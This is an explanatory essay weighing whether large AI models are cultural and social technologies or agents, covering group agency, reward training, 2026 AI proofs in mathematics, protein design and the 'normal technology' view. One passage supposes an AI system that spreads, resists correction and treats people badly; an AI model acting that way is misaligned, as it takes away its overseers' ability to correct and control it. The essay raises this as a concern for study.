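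Large models likewise reorganise what people put into them, for example by rewriting a plain argument in flowery metaphors or condensing a long report into a page. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whose ratings shaped the model's answers. Gopnik called a similar argument "Stone Soup AI", apparently after the folk tale in which travellers boil a stone and villagers add everything that gives the soup its taste. She contrasts such technologies with individual agents in a passage from it that Willison (2025) quotes.

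Farrell and colleagues call the discussion of large models as agents misconceived, mainly because the models lack certain abilities. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it. They build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Cultural and social technologies pass on and organise the results of this activity, and would be useless without someone to produce those results. Large models, as Farrell and colleagues describe them, estimate which sequences of words are probable and generate text from those estimates. More data and computing power would improve the estimates without adding the missing abilities.

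Farrell and colleagues also explain why so many people see large models as agents. Storytellers have always used fictional characters to pass on information, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. People also talk about markets and states as if they had minds, and the law treats companies as persons for some purposes. Chat interfaces encourage people to think of models in the same way.

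Finally, they object on practical grounds that talk of superintelligent agents draws attention away from questions that social scientists know how to study. Models are most accurate in the situations that are most common in their training data, so they might make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would. They might also bring people into contact with unfamiliar ways of life, as John Stuart Mill hoped trade would. Another question is how models will affect the long-running conflict between people who produce information and people who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but each does better when the other charges less, and a few companies that own the models may be able to keep most of the gains.

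The reason about abilities is the most important of these and also the most vulnerable, because it depends on what large models can do and could stop being true as developers change them. Farrell and colleagues accept that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having the abilities they list, since human brains have them. They note that some work in robotics aims at this, but said in 2025 that all such systems were very far from human capacities. The practical reason doesn't depend on what the models can do. Questions about who profits from AI would be worth asking even if large models turned out to be agents, and the chance that they are agents doesn't become less important because it distracts people from other questions.

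### What a summary leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay focuses more on the comparison with institutions than on culture. It starts from the work of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who also worked in political science and economics. Simon held that people have too little time and brainpower to find the best solution to most problems, so they settle for one that is good enough. They also build institutions that help by directing their attention and dividing tasks among many people.

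Farrell and Shalizi connect this to coarse-graining, a term from the study of complex systems for a simplified summary that keeps some features and discards the rest. Macaques make one when they exchange signals of submission and reach a rough consensus about who would beat whom, so that no animal has to remember every fight. A village can rely on gossip, but societies of millions need impersonal summaries such as prices, censuses and official statistics. Farrell and Shalizi place large models next in this series, as coarse-grainings of an enormous body of text.

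Every coarse-graining loses something, and the loss usually suits some people better than others. Their best example comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. This helped honest traders, but the owners of the grain elevators could buy good and poor wheat from farmers and mix them until the blend only just qualified for a higher-priced grade. The farmers suspected that they were losing money but struggled to explain how, because the scheme looked purely technical.

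A made-up case shows how a loss can fall on a few people without anyone intending it. Imagine that an office must plan for 100 visitors using a single number, the minutes of help each will need. Ninety-five of them need 10 minutes and five need 30. A planner who wants the smallest total squared error (each person's distance from the chosen number, multiplied by itself) will choose the average:

(95 × 10 + 5 × 30) / 100 = 11

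The squared error is 1 for each member of the majority and 361 for each member of the minority, so the five people who need more help account for 1,805 of the total 1,900, or 95%. Choosing 20 would give everyone the same squared error of 100, but the total would rise to 10,000. If the planner added up the plain distances without squaring them, the best number would be 10, and the summary would not reflect the minority at all. Which number is best therefore depends on which errors the planner decided to count, and how heavily.

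A language model loses information slightly differently, because it estimates probabilities rather than averages. A perfect model of those 100 people would answer "10" 95% of the time and "30" the other 5%, but never "11". A visitor from the minority who didn't mention their circumstances would still usually get the majority's answer. Mentioning them would help if the training text included enough people like that visitor. This condition comes from what statisticians call smoothing. Shalizi explains that to respond sensibly to a prompt that never occurred in its training text, a model must treat it as similar to others that did, and so ignore some of the differences between them.

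Users can steer a large model towards unusual cases, which they can't do with a census table, so it is misleading to think of the model as one fixed average of humanity. Farrell and Shalizi's general point still holds, because developers who train a model to do well on average accept worse results in rare situations, and the model's output may not show that a situation is rare.

### Relations between people, with a machine in the middle

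Shalizi and Farrell call large models social as well as cultural because each answer links the person asking with the people who wrote the training text. Someone who asks a model how to clean up a spreadsheet is getting help from programmers who once answered strangers' questions on a web forum, but sees only the model. Researchers with access to the model and its training data can use a method called influence functions to trace part of an answer back to particular documents.

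The critic William Cullerne Bown objected that language models are a cultural technology but not a social one, because a market produces a single number and an election produces a winner, while a chatbot produces nothing so definite. Farrell replied in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that bureaucracies create systems of classification that people can use for many different tasks, much as they use language models. This answers the objection, but it also shows how broad the category is. A price, a tax code and a chatbot all summarise what people know, but they work very differently. Calling something a social technology therefore helps a reader know what to look for, but gives little information about how that technology works.

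Farrell and Shalizi oppose the idea that AI could replace government officials with software that does exactly what the leader wants. One of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the American administration, whether firing so many experts might endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

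Their reply draws on Simon's studies of administration. Officials do more than carry out orders, because their orders conflict. During the Depression, an American agency that created public jobs had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Those two goals have no common unit, so a computer has no total error to minimise. Somebody has to make a political choice, often at a low level and repeatedly.

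Farrell and Shalizi expect large models to be very useful for some of the work around such choices. The branches of the American armed forces use different words for the same things, sometimes with serious results, and a model could translate between them. But some of those differences in vocabulary reflect real differences in how the branches operate, which a smooth translation would hide until they caused a problem. Models can also sort thousands of public comments on a proposed rule into common themes. They are worse at finding the one comment that describes a problem nobody had thought of, which may be the most valuable. In China, local officials have long manipulated the statistics by which their superiors judge them, and Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to do the same with the documents that a model processes.

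Farrell and Shalizi make only a "hesitant bet" that governments equipped with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear. Their argument rests mainly on history and general facts about statistical models, with few measurements from offices that use AI. It also needs a comparison between models and human clerks, which they mostly leave to later research. A tired clerk with 300 letters to read will also miss unusual ones, and researchers can test whether the model misses more.

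### Can a social technology be an agent?

Farrell and Shalizi treat it as a category error to see large models as agents in the making. Part of their case rests on grouping the models with older systems that run modern life, such as markets and bureaucracies. They write that these older systems lack anything that could reasonably count as intentionality, which here means having beliefs and aims. Large models, as systems of the same kind, presumably lack it too.

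Many philosophers would reject the claim about bureaucracies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right. List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings to bring the two closer together. Firms, courts, universities and states can meet all three conditions. Economists explain what a firm does by its beliefs and its pursuit of profit, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. List argues that if people can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think it is one.

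The aims of such a group need not belong to any of its members. For example, a charity with a board of three might have a rule that it must dig a well if the village needs one, the ground is suitable and the money is available. The board votes on each condition separately. The first member doubts the need, the second doubts the ground and the third doubts the budget, so each condition passes by two votes to one. The charity must then dig the well, although every board member thinks it should not. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have shown more generally that a group often can't be consistent if it adopts the majority's view on every question. To be consistent, such a group has to form its views less directly from those of its members, and in extreme cases no member shares the group's views.

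List's argument doesn't apply to every social technology. A crowd of pedestrians is not a group agent, and neither are workers who go on strike together. Markets aren't among List's examples and seem unlikely to be group agents, since economists can usually explain a price by the choices of separate buyers and sellers. Farrell and Shalizi's argument is therefore stronger for markets than for bureaucracies. But if even one kind of social technology can be an agent, classifying large models as social technologies doesn't show that they can't be agents.

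List describes group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics. Shalizi makes the same connection, using a story to show how hard it is to separate an organisation from an information-processing system. In January 1956, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. They gave Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students each an index card with the instructions for one part of the program, and the group proved the theorems. This similarity between organisations and information-processing systems supports List's conclusion at least as well as it supports Shalizi's.

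Farrell and Shalizi don't answer List and Pettit directly, though they say that people have regularly treated bureaucracies, nations and markets as if they were intelligent agents. They could question whether group agency is real, which philosophers still dispute. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, sets List and Pettit's theory against an account based on Michael Tomasello's research into how individuals coordinate their intentions. Alternatively, Farrell and Shalizi could accept group agency and say that an organisation's agency comes from its members. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, agrees that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. A large model has no members with goals of their own, so it would lack this source of agency. List would probably reply that an AI system doesn't need members because, unlike a firm, it isn't made up of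 people and can run with little or no human input once they have built and launched it.

In a 2010 essay that Farrell quotes, Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand. He chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. This may be the right way to talk about them, but it offers little comfort about AI, because a system with no intentions could still spread, resist correction and treat people badly. Someone could therefore accept everything Farrell and Shalizi say about intentions and still worry about losing control of AI.

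The objection has limits too. List requires an agent to have something that works like a goal, and it isn't obvious what a chatbot's goal would be when it answers a single question. List also allows that weaker AI systems may be only advanced tools. The argument shows that whether a particular system is an agent depends on how it behaves, not on which family of technologies it belongs to.

### A name that nobody had used

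After defending the library comparison, Lederman and Mahowald give an example of behaviour that they think strains it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the reaction that ended the Terror. This is evidently Robespierre. But probably no human writer had called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

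Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the meaning might come instead from the workers who rated the model's answers, the developers, the user who wrote the prompt, or the reader. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but a reader could interpret words in the sand equally well. It would be simpler to say that the model *intended* the name to stand for Robespierre. According to a view called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if treating it as a rational being that has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should take such examples as some evidence that models have intentions. They add that having intentions would not make models superintelligent, because rabbits and spiders also have beliefs and desires.

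Shalizi rejects this kind of inference. He writes that asking a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, which is different from being one. The disagreement is over whether having an intention requires more than behaving as if one had it across a wide range of situations. Interpretationists think it doesn't, while List thinks it does but still counts the behaviour as good evidence. The Robespierre example is fairly weak evidence by either standard, since it is a single short exchange in which the user asked for a new name, and Lederman and Mahowald themselves say that much more work is needed to establish how reliably models can do this.

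### When training rewards success

Shalizi's account best fits the first stage of training, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns in what people have written. It fits less well once developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for succeeding at tasks.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it behave very differently from one that only imitates text. If one in every hundred published attempts at some kind of problem used a method that works, a model that imitated the texts perfectly would use that method about 1% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers could raise that figure to nearly 100%, and the model would then no longer match the distribution of what people wrote. It might also combine steps in a way that no one had written down. The comparison to a library also fits AlphaGo poorly, because it learned from millions of games against itself.

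The kind of reward also matters. When people score the answers, the model is still learning from human judgement, and Farrell and colleagues count these raters among the many people on whom AI depends. When a computer scores the answers, by running code or checking a proof, the model learns from what worked. People still choose the tasks and write the tests, but they need not know the solution, so this part of training is more like practice than consulting a library.

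Cowen raised a version of this point with Gopnik, saying that models built to reason step by step could prove some theorems and were making small discoveries almost every day. She answered that they work like other models, which can find the general pattern in the web's many examples of people solving mathematical problems step by step and reproduce it elsewhere. She would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and discovered something new about the world. Her reply explains how a model could begin to reason, but doesn't really address what happens when developers reward the reasoning that succeeds and discard the rest.

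Shalizi comes closer to doing so in a footnote. He writes that developers can deliberately train a model to depart from the distribution of its source text, and that training on human feedback already does this to some extent. He calls the possibilities "huge" and says he can't do them justice there. His example is a hobbyist who trained an image generator almost entirely on its own earlier pictures until it produced a consistent fantasy world. The footnote is a considerable concession, because his argument that models are a way of retrieving what people have published relies on their being fitted to reproduce it.

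Farrell and Shalizi also point out that a model trained with an optimiser, a procedure that searches for better settings, need not be an optimiser itself. This limits what the objection can prove, because training a system with rewards doesn't show that it wants the reward, or wants anything. Such training does make the library a less complete description, since a model's abilities now come partly from human texts and partly from its own successful attempts. Gopnik and her colleagues could accept this and still say that the texts came first and that people set the tasks. That would be a claim about AI's origins, which is less informative about what AI could eventually do.

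### What the framing implies about speed

Farrell and colleagues expect the effects of large models to differ from those of steam or electricity, which are not cultural or social technologies. They argue that AI's potential impact is greater if it is a cultural technology, because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They add that no one yet knows whether large models will matter as much. Wikipedia was also a new cultural technology, and its effects may have been limited.

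The historical precedents that Farrell and colleagues draw on point to very different speeds of change. Europeans had been printing books for about three centuries before print helped bring on the French Revolution. By contrast, people converted nearly all recorded text, sound and pictures into digital form around 2000, and could then copy them anywhere instantly.

Farrell argues that new technologies take a long time to put to use because they require deep social and economic changes, and people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. He describes a slow Singularity that is still under way, whereas Shalizi wrote in a 2010 essay that it was over by the end of 1918. A difference this large shows that the idea does little to constrain the dates. Political struggles can hold a technology back for decades, but they can also end suddenly, and the framing offers no way to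 estimate which will happen with AI.

Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future, and they regard disputes about the date of superintelligence as a distraction. But their own hopes depend on how quickly AI's effects arrive. Past societies reduced the harm from print and markets with inventions such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance, and Farrell and colleagues stress that these took long and deliberate effort. There is time to build similar institutions if AI's effects arrive over fifty years, but if they arrive over five, the institutions might come too late to help the people who needed them.

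## Whether models only pass on what people already know

Experiments can test the cultural technology framing's claim that large models only pass on what people have already found out. If the claim is true, models should do well when the answer is a common pattern in human writing and badly when they have to discover it. Children discover things by handling objects and seeing what happens, and scientists by running experiments. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, call large models "efficient imitation engines" and compare them with children on both kinds of task. Hardly anyone disputes that a model's skills begin in human text, but people disagree about whether it can go beyond that text.

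### The teapot and the machine

In the tool experiment, people and models chose among a few objects, such as a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. In an easy test of association, they had to pick the object that goes best with a compass. The obvious answer is the ruler. In a harder test of invention, they had to pick the object that would help someone draw a circle without a compass. The ruler, which people most associate with drawing, is useless for this, but the teapot works because a person can trace around its base.

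Yiu and colleagues gave such problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. On the association questions, the children scored 88%, the adults 85% and GPT-4, the best of the models, 83%. On the invention questions, the children scored 85% and the adults 96%, while GPT-4 scored 76% and the other models between 9% and 59%. The model that scored 9% would have done better by guessing, so it was favouring the wrong object, presumably because of the association with drawing. GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children, and with groups this small, chance could explain much of that gap.

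The other experiment used a machine that lights up when the right object, or sometimes the right combination of objects, is placed on it. Children tried objects as they liked and soon worked out the rule. The models read descriptions of such trials and often drew the wrong conclusion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu said that models can summarise conventional wisdom but "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on" it as a young human can.

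The teapot example is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. In the machine test, children could also choose what to try next, while the models could not. Gopnik could answer that this is exactly the difference between a child and a library. But then the result might show only that the models had no way to act, not that they couldn't have learned from acting.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) let later models explore a version of the machine. The models were good at finding rules in which any one of several objects works, but much worse at finding rules that need a combination of objects, even when the evidence was just as strong. Adults make the same mistake, and children are less prone to it. The models therefore seem to have picked up the bias from text written by adults, which fits Gopnik's account. However, the bias shrank when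 the researchers had the models list many possible rules and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted, so it is not a firm limit on what the models can discover.

The 2023 scores are out of date, but repeating the same questions on the models of late 2026 would show little. Papers and news stories about the teapot have been online for three years, so a perfect score might show only that a model had been trained on them. A better test would use a question whose answer nobody has written down.

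### Fluids that reach infinite speed

Open problems in mathematics meet that condition. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time (blow-up). This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) settled it by showing that a fluid at rest can blow up when pushed by a smooth outside force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

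OpenAI's staff chose the problem and gave its official variants to separate groups of agents, some trying to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others trying to disprove it. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved a version of that problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, encouraged groups to try different approaches, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to share the best insights among the groups.

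The agents supplied the argument itself. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages. They found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

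Credit is disputed because OpenAI began working on the problem after hearing a rumour about unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

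Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on the problem for about a year. Scientific American reported that they started from an idea of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, that the outside force, which others had often overlooked, might be enough to make the equations break down. Terence Tao (2026) explained that the strategy is to keep adding small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The slower motion amplifies each new ripple until it takes over, just in time for the next. With much help from language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge took this strategy as far as the Euler equations with a smooth force.

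On 20 November they published a stronger result than OpenAI's, a blow-up of the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof follows "one of the expected paths". A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats its own shape on ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Mathematicians had therefore already identified the approach, two people directed the project, and AI did much of the work of carrying it out. Lean checked the result. The paper is readable, but Tao thought it still needed proper professional writing. A companion proof for the unforced Euler equations, written with Matei Coiculescu, was easier for people to follow.

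### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how much the count of primes up to a given number can differ from a simple estimate. An equivalent form is that all the relevant zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line.

In August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude had made a partial advance. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%, drawing on what Anthropic described as decades of earlier research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude went through about 650 failed ideas with 60 sub-agents, and that the people involved contributed little except encouragement.

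Alpöge contributed much more to the full proof, which he announced on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he started from a toy problem that combined two ideas, then steered Claude towards a comparable situation in the real problem. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the work. Roughly, an older proof of a similar statement, for a different kind of number system, depends on making an expression vanish many times over at the same points. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and making the length of the chain about the square root of the length of the sum over primes that they were trying to control. Alpöge has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

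He released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, but no paper. That was probably more Lean code than humans had ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Lean confirms that each step follows from the previous ones, but people still have to check that the theorem in the code is really the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) pointed out on the day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

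The proof was checked quickly. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explained why the theorems in the code match the hypothesis as usually stated, and searched the files for hidden assumptions. He also ran the whole proof through Lean and a second, independently written checker, and neither found an error. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original, and six checkers accepted it.

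The proof has been checked, but people's understanding of it lags well behind. Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof for human readers. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright. The comparison to a library fits awkwardly here, because a library holds things that some people understand and others can look up, while this proof established something true before anyone, including its human author, could explain it.

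### Does searching count as finding out?

The claim that models cannot improve on conventional wisdom is false if taken literally. Nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up, and rearranging the existing literature would not have given the answer. People set the question and steered the work, but a research supervisor does the same for a student, and nobody concludes that the student only passed on what the supervisor knew.

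A defender of the claim can reply that the models combined known methods in a huge number of ways, and that a computer picked out the one that worked. The clearest case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs, software scores them, and the best ones are used to make further proposals. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. The gain was in the range of problems it covered. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, remarked that an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results by working at it.

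Whether the same description fits the big proofs depends on what the checker could check, and when. Suppose a proof needs an idea that a model hits on once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that 10,000 independent attempts all miss it is only about 1 in 22,000, and a checker will pick out an attempt that succeeds. If the proof needs two such ideas, and nothing reveals whether the first is right until the second is also in place, each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, and 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance between them. With three ideas, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000. Brute search with a checker that tests only finished proofs is therefore very unlikely to find a long argument, so the search also needs a way to recognise which unfinished arguments are worth continuing.

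OpenAI's agents may have tested parts of their argument by running code, but the Lean translation of the whole argument came only after they had found it. This suggests that a good deal of the judgement about which directions were promising came from the models, or from the staff who told Codex to gather the most useful insights. Developers may well have instilled this judgement in the models by rewarding answers that a computer could check, in which case computer checking still contributed, but during training.

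"Recombination" is also vague. Every proof combines earlier definitions and theorems, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's work combines Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's idea with much else. If this counts as passing on what people already know, most mathematicians have never done anything more. The second reading seems roughly right about how the systems succeed in mathematics, but it does little to defend the claim that they can't succeed.

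*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests a stricter standard. Human culture works like a ratchet, in which each generation starts where the last one stopped, and the paper discusses whether a model could take part in this. The model would have to find something new, recognise how it improves on what came before, and pass it on in a form that others can build on. OpenAI's effort was a partial case. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes worked from an Euler solution that no human had written and that other agents had found less than two days before the final proof, but people noticed its value and handed it over. Sernau's shortening of the Riemann proof, also done with Claude, is another partial case.

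Mathematicians are unsure whether this ratchet will keep turning for people. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated answer might settle the Navier–Stokes problem but spoil it as a source of further advances. The equations matter to mathematicians largely because of the methods they develop in trying to solve them, since engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can do. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics might be "solved" in the way many people think chess and Go have been. If so, models would produce new truths but be rather bad at helping people learn from one another, which is the role Gopnik's framing gives them.

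### Proteins and the laboratory

Mathematics may be the easiest place for a model to discover things, because everything a proof needs is already in the axioms and no experiments or surveys are required. A narrower version of the claim could therefore survive, covering only knowledge that requires experiments in the physical or social world. Gopnik told Cowen that a discovery of this kind would impress her. The mathematics of 2026 doesn't count against this narrower claim.

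Designing proteins is a fair test of whether models only pass on what people already know. A protein's behaviour depends on how its chain of amino acids folds and on what its surface sticks to, and someone has to make the molecule to find out whether a design works. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code, which usually takes specialised biology models. A partner company, Onava, made and tested the proteins.

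In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Onava tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) attached. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and selected which candidates to test. A second experiment changed parts of existing antibodies, which is an easier task. Of 182 redesigned sequences for small antibodies called nanobodies, 128 bound, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of antibody drugs.

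The successes were uneven, with 18 of the 35 hits for one target and only one for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the work. The summary also lists limits that OpenAI acknowledged. Attaching to a target is only a first step, and nobody has yet shown that these proteins are stable, attach to nothing else, or do anything useful in a body. Some of the computer benchmarks may also reward a model for remembering published structures. That worry applies less to the laboratory results, although knowledge of published proteins no doubt helped there too.

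These results are evidence against the view that a model trained mainly on text can't produce something new that works in the physical world, since a random protein would almost never stick to a chosen target. But they do little to weaken the narrower claim. GPT-6.2 proposed 322 proteins, of which 287 failed, and the discovery that the other 35 attach came from Onava's laboratory tests. People decided what to test for, and neither experiment required a model to look at its failures, work out what was wrong with its ideas and design the next trial accordingly, as a child with the lighting-up machine does in a few minutes.

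The narrower claim, though, may describe a model's equipment rather than the model itself. Connecting a capable model to an automated laboratory gives it a way to act on the world and see what happens, and Farrell and colleagues have already accepted that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from learning like this. The claim would then hold longest where equipment can't produce results any sooner. Ten thousand agents can try 10,000 approaches to a theorem over a weekend, but they would still have to wait forty years to see how a pension reform changes the way people retire.

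### Evidence that would separate the readings

Researchers could turn the protein work into a sharper experiment at modest cost. One copy of a model would receive the results for all 322 designs and propose new ones for the same five targets. A second copy would receive the same designs with the results shuffled, and a third would get no results. If only the first copy improved, and by more than a specialised program given the same data, it would be learning from experiment and not just drawing on the literature. Researchers could then let the model choose which designs to test. If it needed far fewer tests than a fixed plan, it would be doing what Gopnik says children do, and the third reading would be harder to defend even in biology. If all three copies did equally well, the third reading would gain support.

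Separating real discovery from sophisticated search is harder, because it depends on what the proofs contain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how human experts unpacked one AI proof in number theory, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Once they have done the same for the full proof, they may find that it joins existing theorems by a route any sufficiently patient specialist could have followed, which would suggest search. But if mathematicians go on to use Claude's chain of theta lifts as a concept in unrelated problems, calling it search will seem strained.

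Researchers could also train a model only on text written before some discovery, say before 1905, and see whether it makes the discovery when given the observations available then. This would rule out copying, which the teapot questions can no longer do. But too little text may survive from before 1905 to train a capable enough model.

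## Normal technology: the steps from a new capability to an effect on society

Before a protein that sticks to its target in a laboratory can treat anyone, someone has to make a drug from it, test it on patients, win a regulator's approval and persuade doctors to prescribe it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most new AI capabilities must go through a similar sequence, and Part I of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out the steps behind their forecast of slow change.

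### Four stages and what slows each one

The sequence begins with invention, which produces new methods such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion follows as use spreads. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, gives each stage an example, a measure and some "speed limits":

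| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Products must work dependably, not just at their best | Uplift studies |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and safety matters | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic indicators |

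In an uplift study, researchers give a product to some people and withhold it from others, then compare the two groups' work. Each measure is evidence about only one step between a new capability and its effect on society. For instance, a survey can show how many people have tried a chatbot, but not whether any firm has reorganised around it.

The stages also affect one another. When people use a product, they expose its faults, developers fix them, and more people then find the product worth using. Narayanan says in his slides that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption also slows innovation.

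The limit on invention is probably the weakest of the four. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that central ideas change nearly that fast. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. An analysis of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But a field can make a lot of progress with one design, as the mathematics of 2026 suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need this limit, since they say their argument holds however fast methods improve.

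Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence on the later stages. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used a transformer. They attribute much of the lag to safety, because complicated models are harder to test for every situation that might arise.

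### Practice that costs nothing and practice that can kill

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a "ladder of generality". With each higher rung, programmers can get a computer to do more things, and each new thing takes less effort. Programmers once had to work out the logic of every task. Machine learning let them collect examples instead, and large language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation app. This trend doesn't guarantee that the top rung will be a system that does everything without anyone having to develop products.

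The essay's main reply compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that taught itself chess. Both improve in a loop: the system acts, the results show what went wrong, and a better version tries again. AlphaZero needed only the rules and a lot of computing power, and within hours it played better than any human. For cars, the same loop took more than two decades. Because a crash, unlike a lost game, can kill someone, developers could expand the driving only modestly with each round.

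A hypothetical fault shows how strong this limit can be. If it appeared once in a million trips, ten test cars making 20 trips a day each would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to run into it once on average. A thousand cars would take 50 days, but a careful company won't put that many on the road until the first ten have done well. A simulator could run a million trips overnight, but it would help only if its designers had reproduced whatever causes the fault.

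Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. They expect this gap in much less dangerous work too. An AI travel agent that books the wrong flight doesn't endanger anyone, but customers won't put up with thousands of wrong bookings while it learns.

Another obstacle is that much of what an organisation's staff know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A hospital's records might show which ward a patient went to without showing that the night manager always keeps two beds free there. A model can't learn this from the internet. It might have to learn it separately in each hospital, and privacy law may stop it from using in one hospital what it learned in another.

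In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan debated whether developers could avoid this slow process. Cotra suggested that practice in settings where it is easy to get might carry over to settings where it is hard to get. After ten million rounds of various video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. She suspected that models lacked the ability to notice their own mistakes and to learn from a few examples. If they reached human level at both, they might become reliable without such long practice at real work.

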